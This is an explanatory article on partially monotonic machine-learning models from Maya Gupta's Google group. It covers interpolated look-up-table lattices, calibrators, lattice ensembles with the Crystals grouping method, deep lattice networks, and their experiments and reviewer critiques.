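# Ensembles of lattices and deep lattice networks: Maya Gupta's work on partially monotonic models

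## Partial monotonicity and the single lattice

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. The people who build the model often already know something about the function they want. For example, a bigger house should not get a lower predicted price if nothing else about the house changes. Partially monotonic models are built to satisfy rules of this kind at every possible input, and from the mid-2010s a group at Google around the researcher Maya Gupta worked out how to train flexible ones. Two papers form the core of that work. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) built such a model as a sum of many small interpolated look-up tables. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) stacked the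 tables into a deep network. Both constructions start from a single table, called a lattice, which is the source of their guarantee.

### What the property covers

Canini and colleagues call a function f monotonic in input d if f(x) ≥ f(z) for every pair of cases x and z with x[d] ≥ z[d] and x[m] = z[m] for all other inputs m, where x[d] is the value of input d in case x. A *partially* monotonic function meets this condition for each input in a chosen set and may rise and fall freely in the rest. In Canini and colleagues' example, the predicted cost of a house should increase with the size of the property, all else equal. Seungil You and colleagues use a loan score, which should rise with the applicant's income "if all other features are unchanged". If the output should fall as an input rises, as with the value of a used car and the kilometres it has driven, one flips the sign of the input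 and applies the same condition.

If a lender's model is monotonic in income, that constrains its scores only for pairs of applicants who match on every other input. The model can still give a well-paid applicant with heavy debts a lower score than a poorly paid applicant with none. It can even give higher earners lower scores on average, if high income in that population tends to accompany something else that lowers the score. Because the definition uses ≥, which allows equality, a score that does not depend on income at all is also monotonic in income.

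Monotonicity in individual inputs also covers joint increases. If one case exceeds another in several monotonic inputs and matches it in the rest, its output is at least as high, because raising those inputs one at a time never lowers the output. Monotonicity does not determine how the output changes when one monotonic input rises and another falls.

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) applies these constraints to fairness. The aim is that any unequal treatment of two people should go in the appropriate direction, for instance in favour of the less fortunate, rather than that their outcomes should be equal.

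### Why anyone wants it

Canini and colleagues give two reasons for requiring monotonicity. First, users can count on the model to behave sensibly in all cases, including untested ones, though whether that makes it interpretable is a further question. Second, a flexible model trained on noisy examples can easily end up with a dip in its price curve where a few odd sales pulled it down. Prior knowledge that rules out the dip works as a *regularizer*, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting noise. Gupta, Pfeifer and You (2017) make the same statistical argument in *TensorFlow Lattice* with driving times, which go up with traffic when all else is the same. A flexible model may not learn this from its data, and may then do badly on new examples.

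Sometimes logic requires the relationship to be monotonic. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gives a delivery a 90% chance of arriving within 38 minutes and an 80% chance of arriving within 40. These statements cannot both be right. The contradiction cannot occur if the desired probability is an input and the predicted time is monotonic in it.

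More often the relationship is a belief about the world, which can be slightly wrong. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this about a YouTube ranking model in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, the paper that introduced the monotonic lattice. A high view count is generally a good sign that a video is worth suggesting, but a very popular video eventually loses its appeal, which the constraint doesn't account for.

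### A table and two ways to read between its entries

A lattice is a look-up table over a grid, plus a rule for computing the output between grid points. If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and has two grid points, the grid points are the corners of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube, and a lattice on S inputs has 2^S corners. The table holds one trained number for each corner, the *corner value*, which is the lattice's output at that corner.

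Canini and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input table: 0 at (0,0), 0.9 at (0,1), 0.8 at (1,0) and 1 at (1,1). What is the output at (0.6, 0.2)?

*Multilinear interpolation* takes a weighted average of all the corner values. The weight of a corner v is a product with one factor per input: x[d] if the corner has a 1 in that position, and 1 − x[d] if it has a 0. As a formula,

weight of v = ∏ x[d]^v[d] · (1 − x[d])^(1 − v[d]), with the product running over all inputs d.

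*Simplex interpolation* uses fewer corners. It starts at the all-zeros corner and switches the inputs to 1 one at a time, from largest to smallest. Here the first input is larger, so the path is (0,0), (1,0), (1,1). The weights of these corners, in order, are the gaps between successive values in the list 1, larger input, smaller input, 0.

| Corner | Corner value | Multilinear weight | Simplex weight |
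|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| (0,1) | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.2 |
| **Output** | | **0.576** | **0.52** |

The two answers differ because the multilinear surface curves smoothly over the square, while the simplex rule cuts the square along its diagonal into two triangles and lays a flat piece over each. With S inputs, the simplex rule produces S! flat pieces.

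The simplex rule is faster than the multilinear rule because it needs S + 1 corner values instead of 2^S, and the sorting takes on the order of S log S steps. Gupta and colleagues timed both on 20 inputs: about 12 milliseconds for multilinear interpolation and 750 nanoseconds for simplex. They had expected simplex to be less accurate, since its fit depends on how the true function lies relative to that diagonal. To their surprise, the difference was usually negligible, provided the inputs were oriented so that the output increased along the diagonal.

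### Why comparing neighbours is enough

Checking whether a nonlinear function is monotonic can be hard. For a general polynomial, it requires finding out whether the derivative changes sign, which means looking for its real roots. For a lattice, it requires comparing the values at corners that are adjacent along the input in question. The example table is monotonic in the first input because 0 ≤ 0.8 and 0.9 ≤ 1, and in the second because 0 ≤ 0.9 and 0.8 ≤ 1.

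These comparisons are *necessary* because the output at a corner is the corner value, so a pair of neighbours in the wrong order violates monotonicity.

To see that they are *sufficient* under multilinear interpolation, Gupta and colleagues pair each corner that has x[d] = 0 with its neighbour at x[d] = 1. Call the two corner values θ and θ′. Their weights share every factor except the one for input d. Write α for the shared part. Together the pair contributes

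α · (θ · (1 − x[d]) + θ′ · x[d])

to the output, and the slope of the whole function in x[d] is therefore the sum of α · (θ′ − θ) over all pairs. No α is negative. If no difference θ′ − θ is negative either, the slope cannot be. In fact the α's add up to 1, so the slope anywhere inside the cube is a weighted average of the slopes along the edges. At (0.6, 0.2) the slope in the first input is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, a mix of the steep lower edge and the nearly flat upper one.

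The simplex rule requires the same comparisons for a different reason. Within each flat piece, the path from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner changes input d from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the slope in d is the change in corner value at that step. In the triangle that contains (0.6, 0.2), the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2. The function is continuous where pieces meet, so if it is non-decreasing in d within every piece, it is non-decreasing in d everywhere.

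For example, a two-input lattice with values 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0), and 0.4 at both (0,1) and (1,1) is non-decreasing in its first input, since 0 ≤ 1 and 0.4 ≤ 0.4. It is not monotonic in its second input, because raising that input from 0 to 1 increases the output from 0 to 0.4 when the first input is 0 but decreases it from 1 to 0.4 when the first input is 1.

Storing corner values also has an advantage over storing polynomial coefficients. The multilinear version of the good table expands to 0.8·x₁ + 0.9·x₂ − 0.7·x₁x₂. Forbidding negative coefficients is an easy way to force a polynomial to be monotonic, but it would exclude this function, which is already monotonic. The corner comparisons admit every monotonic function of this form and no others.

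A cube in D dimensions has 2^(D−1) edges parallel to each axis, so a lattice that is monotonic in all D inputs must satisfy D·2^(D−1) inequalities. That is 4 for two inputs and 524,288 for sixteen. Each inequality is linear and involves two corner values. With a convex measure of error, fitting the corner values under these constraints is therefore a convex problem, and any local optimum is a global one.

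### Calibrators

A multilinear lattice with two grid points per input is linear in each input when the others are held fixed. But real relationships can be nonlinear. For example, the difference between 100 metres and 1 kilometre may matter far more than the difference between 20 and 21 kilometres. A finer grid could capture this, but k grid points per input would require a table of k^D numbers for D inputs.

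Bending each input before it reaches the lattice is much cheaper. A *calibrator* is a piecewise linear function of one input. It has K fixed keypoints a[1] < … < a[K] on the input axis, and training chooses an output value b[k] at each. Between keypoints it draws a straight line. It is monotonic exactly when

b[k] ≤ b[k+1] for k = 1, …, K − 1,

which is the neighbour rule again, in one dimension. The guarantee then carries through: if a raw input rises, its calibrated value does not fall, and so neither does the lattice output.

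In a task about matching business listings, Gupta and colleagues' training procedure learned a calibration curve for a distance input that was close to a logarithm, which an engineer might have chosen by hand. Calibrators also reduce the number of parameters a model needs, most clearly in their experiment on scoring how well an advertisement fits a search query, which used five inputs. Without calibrators, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data) selected four grid points per input, which gave the model 1,024 parameters. The model with calibrators had 57 parameters and was 78.7% accurate, compared with 78.4% without them, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

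Fitting calibrators and corner values together is no longer a convex problem, so training may not find the best available fit. This can reduce accuracy but does not affect monotonicity, since the inequalities hold for whatever values training produces.

### From printers to sixteen inputs

Interpolated tables are much older than machine learning. Old textbooks included them for functions like sin(x), and printers use them to convert colours millions of times a second. The usual way to build one was to fit a function to data and record its values at the grid points, which ignores the error that interpolation adds. *Lattice Regression* (Garcia and Gupta, 2009) instead chose the table entries to minimize the error after interpolation. On printer colours, this cut the mean test error by as much as 25% compared with Gaussian process regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions. The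 lattices had few inputs, fine grids and no monotonicity constraints.

Others had been building small monotonic models since at least the early 1990s. Gupta and colleagues tabulated nineteen earlier methods, among them neural networks with positive weights, pruned decision trees and the first min-max networks. No experiment in the table used more than twelve inputs, and none with a method that *guaranteed* monotonicity used more than eleven. Isotonic regression, which replaces the training labels with the closest monotonic ones, had been used on 100,000 examples, but with only two inputs, and the computation it needs in the general case grows with the fourth power of the number of examples. No other method in the table had been used on more than 3,434 examples.

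The 2016 lattices were a large step forward. Gupta and colleagues trained one lattice on up to 400 million examples. They trained another, with sixteen inputs, fifteen of them monotonic, to decide whether a web page should display a certain element. It classified 63.0% of a deliberately difficult test set correctly, compared with 54.6% for a linear model and 61.3% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees, with no monotonicity guarantee).

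Their results also give modest support to the claim that monotonicity reduces overfitting. On the business-matching task, with 8,000 training examples, removing the constraints lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%. The drop was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about twenty of the 4,000 test cases. On the YouTube ranking task, the constraints lowered accuracy on logged clicks by about half a point, yet the constrained model did better on measures of user engagement in live use. Gupta and colleagues attribute this difference to the logs, which contain only videos that the old system had already ranked highly. The unconstrained model apparently gained accuracy on those videos by violating monotonicity in regions where the logs had little data. If this plausible explanation is right, an ordinary held-out test set can understate the value of the constraints.

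The sixteen-input lattice has 2^16 = 65,536 corner values, more than three for each of its 20,000 training examples. Training took around five hours, mostly spent enforcing the inequalities. One more input doubles the table and slightly more than doubles the constraints. Sixteen was the most anyone demonstrated, and Gupta and colleagues put the practical ceiling for a single machine at "not much more than D = 20", where the table passes a million entries. Better hardware has not helped much. Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*, still give this growth as the reason people usually apply lattices to problems with few inputs. Fifty inputs would take about 10^15 corner values, so Canini and colleagues replaced the single large table with a sum of small ones.

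## Ensembles of small lattices

The output of an *ensemble of lattices* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs of L small lattices, each of which reads only S of the model's D inputs:

F(x) = α₀ + α₁·f₁(x[s₁]) + … + α_L·f_L(x[s_L])

Here s₁ is the set of inputs that lattice f₁ reads, x[s₁] holds their values, and α₁ is the weight on that lattice's output. An input can appear in several lattices. With L lattices of S inputs each, the model has L·2^S corner values, so an extra input no longer doubles its size. On a task with 54 inputs, Canini and colleagues did best with 350 lattices of 6 inputs each, which hold 350 × 64 = 22,400 corner values. One lattice on all 54 inputs would hold 2^54 corner values, or about 1.8 × 10^16.

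The smaller model is also less flexible. A multilinear lattice on six inputs is a polynomial in which each term multiplies at most six inputs. Adding such lattices together doesn't raise that limit, so the ensemble cannot represent an interaction among seven inputs.

### Why the sum is monotonic

The ensemble is monotonic in input d if every small lattice that uses d satisfies the corner comparisons for d and the weights α₁ to α_L are non-negative. When d rises and the other inputs stay fixed, the outputs of these lattices do not fall and the outputs of the remaining lattices do not change, so the weighted sum cannot fall. Monotonic calibrators in front of the lattices preserve this guarantee, as they do for a single lattice.

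These conditions are not necessary. One lattice might fall by 0.1 when d rises while another rises by at least 0.3, and the sum would still be monotonic. In that case one could move some slope from one lattice to the other and make both monotonic. For some sums no such repair exists. Take four inputs a, b, c and d, and the function

F = d · (1 − a − b − c + ab + bc + ac).

Three lattices, on {a, b, d}, {b, c, d} and {a, c, d}, can represent F. The slope of F in d is 1 when a, b and c are all 0 or all 1, and 0 at the other six corners, so F is monotonic in d. But the three lattices cannot all be monotonic in d. If they were, none of their slopes in d would be negative, and because those slopes add up to 0 at the six corners, each would be 0 there. Every combination of values for two of a, b and c occurs at one of the six corners, so all three lattices would be flat in d everywhere, and F could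 never have a slope of 1.

Canini and colleagues' constraints allow only a subset of the monotonic ensembles, but each inequality still involves just two numbers in one small table. Some of their tasks have around 100,000 inequalities, and checking them all at every training step would be slow. They used LightTouch, which Gupta and colleagues had also tried. At each step, it penalizes violations of a few randomly chosen inequalities, and it learns which ones to prioritize. The model may violate some inequalities during training, but a full correction at the end enforces them all.

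### Merging small lattices into one

Canini and colleagues prove that any ensemble of this form equals a single lattice on all D inputs, under either interpolation rule. An example with two lattices that share an input shows why. Let f₁ be the four-value table from the previous section, on inputs 1 and 2. Let f₂ be a lattice on inputs 2 and 3, with the values in the table below. The merged lattice's value at each of its eight corners is the sum of the outputs of f₁ and f₂ there.

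| Inputs 1, 2, 3 | f₁ | f₂ | Merged corner value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The merged lattice matches the sum at the corners by construction, and multilinear interpolation makes it match in between as well. The weight of a three-input corner is its weight in inputs 1 and 2 times either x[3] or 1 − x[3]. Since f₁ contributes the same value to two corners that differ only in input 3, and the two factors add up to 1, input 3 drops out and leaves exactly f₁(x). Input 1 drops out of f₂'s contribution in the same way, leaving f₂(x).

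Under the simplex rule, the path for the point (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) visits the corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Without input 3, the two middle corners both become (1,0), and their weights add up to 0.4. The weights are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same ones f₁ uses on its own. Dropping an input always merges two neighbouring corners of the path in this way. The merged output is 0.82, with 0.52 from f₁ and 0.30 from f₂.

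With more lattices the argument applies to each in turn. The weights α multiply the corner values, and α₀ is added to every corner.

The theorem means that training an ensemble is a restricted way of training one big lattice. Merging the ensemble into that lattice can also save time and memory when the small lattices overlap heavily. On a task with 14 inputs, Canini and colleagues got the best accuracy from 300 lattices of 9 inputs, which hold 153,600 corner values. They merged these into one 14-input lattice with 16,384 values, which cut memory use and evaluation time by a factor of 10. The ensemble had over nine times as many corner values as the merged lattice, but it could represent fewer functions because it could not include products of ten or more inputs. With 54 inputs, a fully merged lattice would need 2^54 values, which is too many to store.

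Merging works only if the lattices share calibrators. If f₁ and f₂ calibrate input 2 with different curves, a merged lattice with one calibrated value for input 2 cannot in general reproduce both curves.

### Crystals

Inputs whose effects simply add up can go in different lattices. Two inputs have to share a lattice when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so it matters which inputs are grouped together.

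The easy option is to draw each lattice's inputs at random. One can train K such ensembles, which Canini and colleagues call *random tiny lattices*, and keep the one that does best on held-out data, at K times the cost. Their alternative, *Crystals*, first estimates which inputs interact:

1. Train a two-input lattice on every pair of inputs. That is 66 lattices for 12 inputs and 1,431 for 54, and they can all train in parallel.
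2. Compute the *torsion* of each pair, which is the squared difference between the slopes of opposite edges. For the table f₁ it is ((0.9 − 0) − (1 − 0.8))² = 0.49. This is also the square of −0.7, the coefficient of x₁x₂ when one writes the table as a polynomial. A pair whose effects simply add up has a torsion of 0.
3. Divide the L·S places in the ensemble among the inputs. Each input gets at least one, and the rest go out in proportion to an input's median torsion with the others.
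4. Fill the lattices at random, using those counts.
5. Go through all pairs of lattices and swap inputs between them whenever a swap raises the ensemble's score. Stop when no swap helps.

The score is the total torsion of all pairs of inputs that share a lattice, with a pair's torsion multiplied by γ each time the pair is repeated. With the default γ = ½, a pair with torsion 0.49 adds 0.49 the first time, 0.245 the second and 0.1225 the third. If γ were 1, the best arrangement would put the same strongly interacting inputs in every lattice, while γ = 0 would make the lattices more diverse than necessary.

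Suppose a model of house prices has the lattices {size, garden} and {district, age}, with torsions of 0.02 and 0.03. If the torsion is 0.49 for size and district and 0.01 for garden and age, then swapping garden with district raises the score from 0.05 to 0.50.

This search can stop at an arrangement that no single swap improves, even if a better one exists. Canini and colleagues considered adding random moves to avoid this but found the simple version good enough, and it takes a small fraction of the total training time. A more basic limitation is that torsion measures only interactions between pairs of inputs. Suppose an output is 1 exactly when an odd number of three yes/no inputs are on, and all eight input combinations are equally common. Then no pair shows any torsion, even though the effect of each input depends on the other two.

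The open-source library offers both methods and also lets the user pick groups by hand, according to TensorFlow's reference page for *tfl.configs.CalibratedLatticeEnsembleConfig*. In a TensorFlow tutorial on heart-disease data, the preliminary model trains for only 10 passes through the data, compared with 500 for the final model, because rough estimates of the interactions are enough. Crystals scored 0.912 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, and two random ensembles scored 0.901 and 0.913. The test set has only about sixty patients, so these differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

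### Training and speed

Canini and colleagues describe two ways to train an ensemble. *Joint* training fits all the corner values and calibrators at once. The weights α are then redundant, because scaling the corner values has the same effect. *Independent* training fits each lattice to the labels separately, possibly in parallel, and then fits the weights. A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes some of them to zero, which leaves fewer lattices to evaluate. A penalty on their squares makes the result more like a plain average. Joint training is slower and overfits more easily for the same S, but it lets the lattices specialize.

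The calibrators offer a similar choice. An ensemble can have one per input, which all lattices share, or a separate set for each lattice. For 500 lattices of 5 inputs on a 29-input task, that is 29 calibrators or 2,500. Canini and colleagues tested both choices on such an ensemble, with random groups:

| Training | Calibrators | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Separate | 74.78% |
| Joint | Shared | 74.48% |
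| Independent | Separate | 72.80% |

Independent training cost about two points. Sharing calibrators cost 0.3, a modest price where merging is useful.

Later measurements fit the idea that jointly trained lattices specialize. In *Quit When You Can*, Wang, Gupta and You (2018) studied lattice ensembles in use at a large internet company. They evaluated the lattices one at a time and stopped once the running total made the final decision nearly certain. A five-lattice model needed an average of 1.54 lattices after joint training and 1.18 after independent training. Wang and colleagues think that a lattice trained alone resembles the whole ensemble more closely, so the others add less.

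In their paper, the five lattices each use 13 of 16 inputs, in groups chosen to maximize interactions as in Canini and colleagues, and the company had to evaluate that model on more than a trillion examples a day. The jointly trained version took about 5 microseconds per example, or 1.8 with early stopping, which changed 0.44% of the decisions. Another model had 500 random lattices, each using 8 of 30 inputs, and took 322 microseconds per example, or 177 with early stopping. If every lattice is monotonic, early stopping preserves the monotonicity guarantee, because raising a monotonic input never lowers any running total and so cannot turn an acceptance into a rejection.

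Canini and colleagues compared a lattice ensemble with a random forest on a task with about 50 inputs. The forest needed roughly ten times as much evaluation time and memory. When each lattice has its own calibrators, calibration can take up a third of an ensemble's evaluation time, because the program has to look up a calibrated value for every input of every lattice. Sharing calibrators across lattices reduces this to one lookup per input.

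### Four experiments

**Adult**, a dataset of census records, was the only public dataset of the four. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Canini and colleagues used 12 inputs, four of them monotonic, including education and weekly working hours. They trained on 29,307 people and tested on 9,769. The Crystals model had 50 lattices of 5 inputs each, with separate calibrators and joint training.

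| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.56% | 85.21% |
| Single lattice, unconstrained | 86.34% | 84.96% |
| Single lattice, monotonic | 86.29% | 85.36% |
| Crystals, monotonic | 86.25% | 85.53% |

The monotonicity constraints made the single lattice slightly worse on the training data and 0.40 points better on the test data, as one would expect if they prevent overfitting. This is the only one of the four experiments that isolates the effect of the constraints by comparing a lattice model with and without them.

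The effect amounts to about 39 people. Accuracy varied by only a few hundredths of a point over five training runs, but all the runs used the same test set. Random sampling of a test set this size gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.36 points, though the error is smaller for the difference between two models that agree on most people. Moving from the single monotonic lattice to Crystals adds another 0.17 points, or about 17 people, and this gain combines the effects of smaller lattices and separate calibrators.

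In one experiment, Canini and colleagues trained models to score the quality of a match from 0 to 4, using 12 inputs, ten of them monotonic. They used 115,977 examples for training and 31,980 more recent ones for testing. Every lattice had two inputs, so only 66 pairs of inputs were possible, but there are about 5.7 billion ways to choose eight of those pairs. They compared Crystals with the best of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 random ensembles, using cross-validation to select the best in each case.

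Crystals had a substantially lower error than a single random draw. For mid-sized ensembles, such as 32 lattices, it used about 1,000 times less computation than random search. This is strong evidence that torsion finds useful pairs. But pairs are also the easiest case for the method, since Crystals has already trained a lattice on every pair. It is harder to tell how well pairwise scores guide the choice of six-input groups, and none of the four experiments compares the two methods on larger groups.

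In the 54-input task, the models had to decide whether a candidate result was a good match for a user. Nine of the inputs were monotonic. Canini and colleagues trained on the oldest 500,000 examples, tuned on the next 100,000 and tested on the newest 200,000. Over a broad range of ensemble sizes, Crystals was 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points more accurate than a random forest, a difference of 500 to 600 test cases. Both were around 95% accurate. The best forest had 350 trees and took up about a gigabyte, which Canini and colleagues say made training and evaluation ten times slower than for Crystals.

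This experiment shows that the method works well beyond sixteen inputs, but not that monotonicity caused the gain, because forests and lattice ensembles differ in many other ways. For example, a forest's output jumps between constant levels, while a lattice's output changes continuously.

The 29-input task was to decide whether a web page should show a certain visual element. Twenty-one of the inputs were monotonic, and there were 88,715 training examples. One test set, of 11,150 examples, came from the same deliberately difficult collection as the training data. The other, of 65,372 examples, was a uniform random sample from a larger set of countries, and so was closer to real use. Canini and colleagues trained ten models of each kind.

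| Model | Difficult test set | Realistic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 75.23% | 90.51% |
| Crystals | 75.18% | 91.15% |

The models tied on familiar data, but Crystals scored 0.64 points higher on the broader sample, a difference of about 420 cases. Canini and colleagues conclude that the constraints helped the model generalize to regions where training data were sparse. The results fit that explanation, much as the earlier YouTube result did. But the smoothness of the lattices could be responsible instead, and separating the two explanations would require results from an unconstrained Crystals model on the same test set.

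### The reviewers' objections

The conference published seven reviews of the paper by Canini and colleagues, and several criticize the evidence. Three of the four datasets were private, so nobody outside Google could try other methods on them. Each experiment used only one dataset, and one reviewer asked whether the findings would hold on the others. Another wanted training times alongside the evaluation times, but the published paper gives only the rough tenfold ratio for the 54-input task.

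One reviewer asked for a comparison with an earlier monotonic method by Kotłowski and Słowiński, which adjusts the training labels and then fits an ensemble of rules. The final paper cites the method but does not test it, on the grounds that it scales poorly and does not guarantee monotonicity on new cases. Yet Gupta and colleagues list the same method as guaranteeing monotonicity in their table of earlier work.

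The most serious objection is that the experiments include no *boosted trees*, which are sums of small decision trees where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. A reviewer wrote that XGBoost, a popular program for training them, "easily achieves over 86% accuracy on Adult", and that RuleFit, which combines rules taken from trees, reaches 86.4%. Crystals reached 85.53%. The comparison is loose because the reviewer's figures come from other people's experiments, which may have used different test sets and inputs. Still, the difference between RuleFit and Crystals is 0.87 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.57-point spread among the four models in the Adult experiment.

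Gupta and colleagues had tried boosted *stumps*, trees with a single split, on their advertising task. These scored 75.4%, 3.3 points below the lattice. But a sum of stumps cannot represent interactions between features, so this result is weak evidence of how boosting with deeper trees would perform.

The objection does not affect the guarantee, because the proof does not depend on any dataset. But it weakens the claim that the guarantee does not reduce accuracy, since a random forest may not have been the strongest unconstrained competitor. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) later discusses XGBoost and Crystals together as alternatives to its own method, and uses public data on arrests, blog posts and loans.

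## Deep lattice networks

In the 2016 ensembles, one layer of calibrators transforms the inputs nonlinearly, and a second layer of small lattices combines them. Seungil You and colleagues stacked more layers and trained them all together. Their *deep lattice network* (DLN) alternates calibrators and lattices with *linear embeddings*, layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs with learned weights. The layers can be arranged in many orders, but every DLN in the final paper's experiments uses the same six-layer sequence.

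### From input to output

One of the tasks, User Intent, has 49 inputs, 19 of them monotonic. You and colleagues give the total number of trained parameters (27,903), the number of keypoints per calibrator (100), and the number and size of the lattices. Only one division of the total fits these settings:

| Layer | Contents | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calibrators | 49 curves | 4,900 |
| 2. Linear embedding | 58 sums of monotonic inputs, 92 sums of the others | 4,012 |
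| 3. Calibrators | 150 curves | 15,000 |
| 4. Lattices | 30 lattices of 5 inputs | 960 |
| 5. Calibrators | 30 curves | 3,000 |
| 6. Linear embedding | one sum and a constant | 31 |

Each raw input first passes through its own calibrator, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The embedding then forms 58 weighted sums of the 19 monotonic inputs, with no negative weights, and 92 sums of the other 30 inputs, with weights of either sign. Another calibrator maps each sum nonlinearly to a number between 0 and 1, the range a lattice needs. The 150 results go in random order to the 150 inputs of the 30 lattices. A last set of calibrators transforms the lattice outputs nonlinearly, and the final layer adds them up.

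The calibrators make the DLN a relative of ordinary neural networks, whose most common building block is the *ReLU*, a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. You and colleagues show that a calibrator equals

b[1] + Σ α[k] · ReLU(x − a[k]),

where α[k] is the change in slope at keypoint a[k]. A curve that climbs with slope 2 and then with slope 0.5 has α values of 2 and −1.5. It is monotonic although one coefficient is negative. In terms of the α's, monotonicity requires that no running total be negative. You and colleagues store the heights b[k] instead, because then it is enough to compare neighbours.

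Earlier models placed keypoints according to the distribution of the input. Inside a deep network, that distribution changes as the preceding layers learn, so You and colleagues space the keypoints evenly over a fixed range and clip inputs outside it. They give the range as −100 to 100 for all calibrators, which puts 100 keypoints about two units apart. This spacing looks very coarse for the fifth layer, whose inputs are lattice outputs that start out mostly between 0 and 1. No keypoint lies in that interval, so the calibrators act as straight lines on most inputs until training spreads the lattice outputs over a wider range.

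### How the guarantee passes through the layers

Each calibrator, embedding and lattice satisfies its own inequalities. If a unit has at least one monotonic input, its output counts as a monotonic input to the next layer.

Suppose a lattice's inputs are one sum of monotonic inputs and four sums of other inputs. Its output can rise or fall as the other four sums increase, but the next calibrator must still be non-decreasing. Otherwise, it could turn an increase caused by the monotonic sum into a decrease.

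To see that the rule is enough to guarantee monotonicity, suppose one monotonic raw input rises and all other raw inputs stay fixed. In every layer, the values that count as monotonic rise or stay the same. The remaining values don't change, because nothing monotonic feeds into them. In the last layer, the weights on the monotonic values are non-negative, so the final sum cannot fall.

Only 19 of the 49 raw inputs are monotonic, but their constraints should reach most of the lattices. With 58 monotonic sums assigned at random to 30 lattices, 27 or 28 of the lattices should receive at least one. This may be why the embedding keeps monotonic and non-monotonic inputs in separate sums. The guarantee would allow a mixed sum if the monotonic inputs had non-negative weights, but that sum would then need a monotonic calibrator. Keeping the inputs separate leaves 92 calibrators free to rise and fall.

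Like the ensemble's constraints, the rule excludes some monotonic functions that the same layers could express. For example, two decreasing calibrators in a row make an increasing function, but the rule forbids them on a monotonic input.

### Learning which inputs to combine

Crystals has to train a lattice for every pair of inputs before the main training starts. That would be 4,005 lattices for the 90 inputs in You and colleagues' version of the Adult task. They found that this step could take up much of the training time once there were more than 50 inputs.

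The embedding makes the search unnecessary. Each lattice takes weighted sums of the inputs, and training adjusts these weights along with the model's other parameters. If two inputs interact, training can increase their weights so that both reach the same lattice. Assigning the sums to lattices at random matters much less than assigning raw inputs at random would, because any sum can learn to represent any input of its kind.

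A sum can also represent something that no single input measures, such as total debt across three loans. A five-input lattice can then model interactions among more than five raw inputs, since each lattice input can depend on many raw ones.

Corner values are harder to interpret in a DLN than in a single lattice. In a single lattice, a corner stands for a definite case, such as a large house in a good district. In a DLN, it stands for high or low values of five weighted sums, each of which may draw on dozens of inputs. Seungil You and colleagues list interpretability and ease of debugging among their model's advantages, and a reviewer asked them to explain why. Monotonicity is still easy to state and rely on, but the inside of the network is much less clear than a look-up table.

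### Projecting each update

Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, each using a batch of examples, and any step can break the inequalities. Seungil You and colleagues therefore follow every step with a *projection*, which moves the parameters to the nearest values that satisfy the inequalities. Canini and colleagues had enforced all the inequalities only at the end of training.

In the embedding, the projection sets every negative weight on a monotonic input to 0. The weights start at random values with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first projection sets only about one in forty to 0. A constant offsets the large positive sums that these initial weights would otherwise produce.

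For a calibrator, the projection averages neighbouring heights that are in the wrong order. If a step leaves the heights at 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the middle two both become 0.4. The projection repeats this wherever an average creates a new violation, and its running time is proportional to the number of keypoints.

Lattices are harder to keep monotonic because each corner value has several neighbours. A lattice with nine monotonic inputs has 512 values and 2,304 inequalities, and repairing one inequality can break another. Seungil You and colleagues split the inequalities into groups, solve the groups in parallel and repeat until the solutions agree to within 10⁻⁷. The computation time grows with S·2^S for a lattice of S inputs, so it helps to keep lattices small even in a deep network.

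A reviewer asked what share of training time the projections take and how total training time compares with that of other models. The final paper gives these growth rates but no measured times.

### Why lattices alone are not enough

Under multilinear interpolation, lattices stacked directly on one another can be equivalent to a single lattice. Suppose f₁ reads inputs 1 and 2, f₂ reads inputs 3 and 4, and a top lattice reads f₁ and f₂. Each term of the top lattice multiplies either f₁ or 1 − f₁ by either f₂ or 1 − f₂. Because f₁ and f₂ share no inputs, no input multiplies itself, and the result is a polynomial that a single four-input lattice can represent. Seungil You and colleagues prove this for any number of layers, provided that the lattices feeding a common lattice read separate inputs.

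That condition is essential because if f₁ = x₁x₂ and f₂ = x₂x₃, their product contains x₂², which no multilinear lattice with two grid points per input can produce. An embedding creates such overlaps by sending the same input to many lattices. Calibrators between the layers also prevent the collapse, by transforming f₁ and f₂ nonlinearly before the next lattice combines them.

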